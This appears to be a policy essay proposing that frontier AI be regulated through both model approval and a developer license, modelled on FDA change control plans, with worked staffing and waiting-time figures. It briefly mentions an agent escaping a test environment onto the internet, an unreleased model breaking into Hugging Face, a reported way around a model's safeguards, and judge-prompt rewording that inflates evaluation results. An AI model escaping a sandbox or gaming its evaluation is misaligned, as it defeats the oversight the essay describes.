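Test integrity is easy to get wrong because developers often have one AI model, a judge, grade another model's answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of software that writes doctors' notes. Changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A developer could therefore make a model look safer just by rewording the judge's instructions. Examiners would check that the developer locks the judge's version and instructions before each test.

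The model approval would cover what one model can do. Outside evaluators would test its dangerous abilities, try to get past its safeguards and check that the developer can withdraw it. The approval would state the permitted uses and tools, but would not clear every product that other companies build on the model. The FDA is considering a similar limit for medical devices. A developer could file information about a general model with the agency, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the filing would not authorize the model for any device. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

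A single record would connect the two permissions. Like an aircraft factory's production limitation record, it would list every frontier model the developer has, including research models it does not plan to sell. For each approved model, the record would also contain a digital fingerprint of the weights, the current system prompt and safeguard settings, the permitted tools and the companies that may host the model. An inspector could compare this entry with the service customers are using.

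### One year at a hypothetical developer

Suppose a licensed company runs its model on its own servers. Over a year, it releases one new model and four updates, changes its system prompt or safeguards thirty times, and has one incident.

The review of the new model takes 30 days, based on a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. He has proposed that developers submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The other review times are guesses. The routes resemble the FDA's classes for changes to drug manufacturing. The choice among them follows Abou Mrad and colleagues, who argue that a change needs more evidence if it could do more harm, reach more people or be harder to reverse.

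| Event | Number | Route | Days each waits | Total days waiting | Total examiner-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 1 | Prior approval | 30 | 30 | 200 |
| Update that lets the model make payments | 1 | Prior approval of what changed | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Update within an approved change plan | 3 | Notice with a waiting period | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| Change that loosens a safeguard | 2 | Prior approval | 10 | 20 | 20 |
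| Change that tightens or repairs a safeguard | 6 | Notice on the same day | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Change to the prompt's wording or tone | 22 | Log only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incident | 1 | Report within 72 hours | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Yearly license audit | 1 | None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **Total** | | | | **80** | **438** |

An examiner-day is one examiner's working day. At 220 working days a year, this developer would occupy about two full-time examiners.

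The payment update needs prior approval even if the developer doesn't change the weights, because the model could now lose people's money. The developer can tighten a safeguard without waiting for approval, since a delay would leave users less safe. But it still needs to tell the regulator, because a filter that blocks too much can stop a hospital from getting an answer it needs.

During a test of an unreleased model, an agent gets onto the internet through a flaw in the test environment. The developer stops the tests and reports the escape. Examiners then find out who knew about the flaw, and the regulator bars similar tests until the developer has fixed it. The developer can keep selling its existing model because that model was not involved.

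If every change needed prior approval, the waiting time would rise to 390 days: 30 for the new model, 60 for the four updates and 300 for the thirty smaller changes. Some of those reviews could overlap, but the company would still be waiting for much of the year. With the separate routes it waits 80 days, and customers can keep using the existing version for 50 of them.

The saving depends on how the developer classifies its changes. If eight of the 22 logged changes needed prior approval instead, the waiting time would double to 160 days. This gives the developer a reason to call a change minor, so the yearly audit would include reading the log.

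### Approving changes in advance

The three updates on the notice route rely on a plan that the regulator approved along with the model. The FDA already approves such plans for AI-enabled medical devices and calls them predetermined change control plans, which Congress put into law in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a change that follows an approved plan needs no new application, as long as the device is safe and effective without the change. A company therefore cannot sell an unsafe or ineffective device on a promise to improve it later.

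The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. In practice, the process works like this:

1. The company lists the changes it expects to make.
2. It chooses a test for each change and sets the passing score in advance.
3. It assesses the risks of each change and of all the changes together.
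4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.
5. The company later makes a change and runs the test. If the device passes, the company can release the change without asking again. If it fails, the company cannot use this route.

The maker of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, for example, retrained it under a plan in the original authorization, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out, on patients whose data the maker had kept out of training. The maker also had to show that the new version did no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

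Apple's plan for the Apple Watch feature that looks for irregular heart rhythms lists the software changes that make up "the region of potential changes", according to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024 had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

These plans also connect the product to the firm. In *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), IMDRF, a group of medical device regulators, expects a company to carry out its plan within its existing quality system. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), an earlier version of its guidance, explains the legal consequences. For devices that need full premarket approval, the agency must refuse a plan if the company's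 manufacturing breaks the quality system rules. For devices that it clears because they resemble an existing one, it can refuse in some cases. This is a good precedent for the paired scheme, since a regulator should not let a developer approve its own changes without first examining how it makes them.

### Where a change plan would fail for a general-purpose model

A plan covers only changes within the device's original intended use. Fibresolve's intended use is narrow, but people use a chatbot for legal advice, coding and much else. If a regulator accepted "general assistance" as the intended use, almost any change would qualify, including the payment update.

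A general-purpose model also has no obvious passing score. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA paper does not explain how a company should develop the requirements on which its passing scores would be based. She also notes that a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct change, which leaves the company with no planned change to test.

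Nobody has tried these plans on a regulated generative device, and MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, although Lenz says that in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. This trade makes sense for mistakes that a doctor can notice and correct, but much less sense for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

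The plan can still work for a narrow group of changes to a frontier model. It could cover further training that adds no tools or permitted uses, if the update passes a fixed set of safety tests. The developer would have to compare each update with the version the regulator approved, because small losses add up. Suppose the approved model gives dangerous answers to 1% of test requests, and each update may be half a percentage point worse than the version it is compared with. After three updates, the rate could reach 2.5% if the developer compares each with the one before it, but no more than 1.5% if it compares each with the approved version. American device law has a similar safeguard. A company that compares a new device with an older one may not use a version changed under a plan as the older device.

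The evaluator, not the developer, would have to hold the test questions. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that even a sealed set of cases stops being independent once its results guide revisions. The evaluator could tell the developer only whether an update passed, though this would make failures harder to fix. The evaluator would also need to replace the questions from time to time.

### Matching the sanction to the fault

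| Fault | Sanction |
|---|---|
| An approved model turns out to be more dangerous than its tests suggested | Restrict or withdraw the model |
| The developer reports late or calls major changes minor | Require prior approval for all changes |
| Agents escape from tests, or thieves could easily take the weights | Limit new training or internal use |
| The developer falsifies tests or hides an incident | Suspend the license |

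A developer can follow every rule and still release a dangerous model, because tests miss rare failures. Withdrawing that model removes the danger without punishing the rest of the company. But withdrawal does little if a model escapes during a test, since that model may never have been on sale. For that, the regulator needs to be able to restrict work inside the company, as the FAA did when it limited Boeing's output. A limit on training also gives the developer a strong incentive to fix the problem, because rivals will keep improving their models.

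Taking away the notice and log routes is a useful middle step. In the worked year it would raise the waiting time from 80 days to 390, a serious burden, but the developer could stay in business.

Suspending the license is the hardest sanction to use. If hospitals and banks depend on the company's models, shutting them all down could do more harm than the fault, and the company's managers would know it. A suspension could instead stop new training and releases but let approved models that are still safe run under supervision until customers have had time to switch. The FDA made a similar choice when it kept one of Ranbaxy's drugs available because no other company supplied it. The suspended company would still have to protect its weights. None of these sanctions can recall a model whose weights the developer has published.

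### Speed and staffing

A government review of a frontier model could take longer than its developer takes to release the next one. In *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) supports mandatory vetting but admits that developers release frontier models every few months, while FDA approval can take years. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in 2026, after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years.

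The paired scheme addresses this in two ways. Examiners look at the company's security and procedures before the model is ready, so they can spend the 30-day review on the model. The change plan then keeps most later changes out of the queue. If examiners need more time, the regulator could extend the review once and publish its reasons. Examiners working to a deadline will still miss some faults that a longer review would find.

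Finding enough examiners is a harder problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models when developers volunteer them, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks that people who can test frontier models properly will be the scarcest resource, since expertise has increasingly moved to private companies.

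The worked year understates the problem because two examiners per developer is an average. If ten examiners spend 20 working days on each new model and five developers release models in the same month, the regulator needs 50 examiners that month. At an assumed $500,000 a year for each examiner, including equipment, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 30. A budget of $100 million would pay for 200, if that many qualified people were willing to work for the government. The regulator could borrow examiners from other countries or stagger the submissions, but staggering them would delay some developers.

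### Independence and paper compliance

Evaluators who depend on developers' money may hesitate to fail them. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated those securities. Sexton similarly worries that the private assessors in the FRONTIER Act could become rubber stamps.

The council suggests that only money from outside the industry should pay for writing the standards, while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. In the paired scheme, developers would also pay fees to the regulator, which would choose the evaluator and pay it. Evaluators now see a model at the developer's discretion, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. If access were a condition of the license, a developer could not shut out an evaluator that had criticized its last model. Evaluators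 might still go easy on a company that they hoped would hire them.

A developer could also keep perfect records that do not match what it does. Jayapal's framework would require executives to certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. This would make lying riskier, but an honest executive could still certify a procedure that does not work.

Unannounced checks would be harder to satisfy on paper. Suppose that a developer runs an unrecorded version of its model on one day in ten. If inspectors compare the running service with the record on 12 randomly chosen days a year, the chance that they catch it at least once is

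$$1-0.9^{12}\approx 0.72$$

Inspectors would need access to the servers, since the developer could otherwise send them the approved model's fingerprint while running a different model. They should also record the checks that found no problems, which the FAA did not do at Boeing.

### The government veto

Opponents of a veto distrust the officials who would use it. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects model approval to lead to regulatory capture, politicization and legal uncertainty. He argues that officials would punish companies they dislike, and that the risk is especially high for AI because people use it to create speech.

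Recent events support part of his argument. On June 12, 2026, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting the model down. Another company had told officials about a way around the model's safeguards. Londoño writes that the government gave only verbal evidence and the public learned of the claims from the press. Officials later lifted the restriction without explaining what had changed.

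Sexton uses the same case to argue for mandatory vetting. He writes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, and asks whether a similar report about it would have led to a similar order. In his view, the White House already has a veto, so Congress should replace it with a process that treats every developer alike.

The two authors agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Londoño opposes approval modeled on the FDA, but he concedes that even a restrictive system set up by Congress would provide public reasons and a chance to appeal, which the informal system lacks. He wants Congress to set clear rules that apply only to significant risks. The two mainly disagree about whether a developer should need permission before every release.

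The paired scheme could limit misuse in four ways:

- The regulator could act only on faults listed in the law, and would have to publish its reasons.
- If it restricted a model because of a newly discovered weakness, it would have to test comparable models for the same weakness.
- Restrictions would expire unless the regulator renewed them on new evidence.
- An independent tribunal would hear appeals, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for FAA certificates.

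The second rule answers Sexton's question about GPT-5.5. But officials would still choose which models counted as comparable, and a developer could lose months of sales before winning an appeal.

Anthropic's later draft bill goes further. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that there was a near-term risk of harm on the scale set in the FRONTIER Act. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. This would make political misuse much harder, but it would also prevent the government from blocking a model merely because the company had falsified its tests.

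A developer license gives a hostile official a second way to hurt a company. That is a strong reason to require proof of specific misconduct before suspending a license, and to leave the decision to someone outside the White House.

### Two simpler schemes

A government could choose model approval alone or a developer license alone. Applied to the same hypothetical year, the three schemes compare like this:

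| | Model approval alone | Developer license alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days waiting | 390 | 0 | 80 |
| Examiner-days | 700 | 150 | 438 |
| Outside test of each new model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Control of security, tests and internal use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main sanction | Withdraw the model | Limit or suspend the developer | Either |

The first column assumes that every change needs prior approval. A regulator could reduce the burden by ignoring small changes, but the developer could then weaken a safeguard the day after approval. The regulator could also accept a developer's change plans without licensing the developer, but it would then be relying on a company it had not examined. Model approval alone would also not cover break-ins by unreleased models, like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

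A license alone is the cheapest option for everyone, and the developer never has to wait for a model to be approved. But the FDA found in its software pilot that judging the developer cannot replace reviewing its products. The regulator could make outside testing a condition of the license, but the tests would protect nobody if the developer could ignore the results. Requiring the developer to act on them would make the license include a form of model approval.

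A government that could set up only one at first should probably start with the license. It covers hazards that begin before release and creates the records that model approval would later depend on. The regulator could add approval for the riskiest models as the tests improved. Until then, it could not stop a licensed developer from releasing a model that outside experts thought was dangerous, so the law would still need to provide for an emergency order like the one in the FRONTIER Act.
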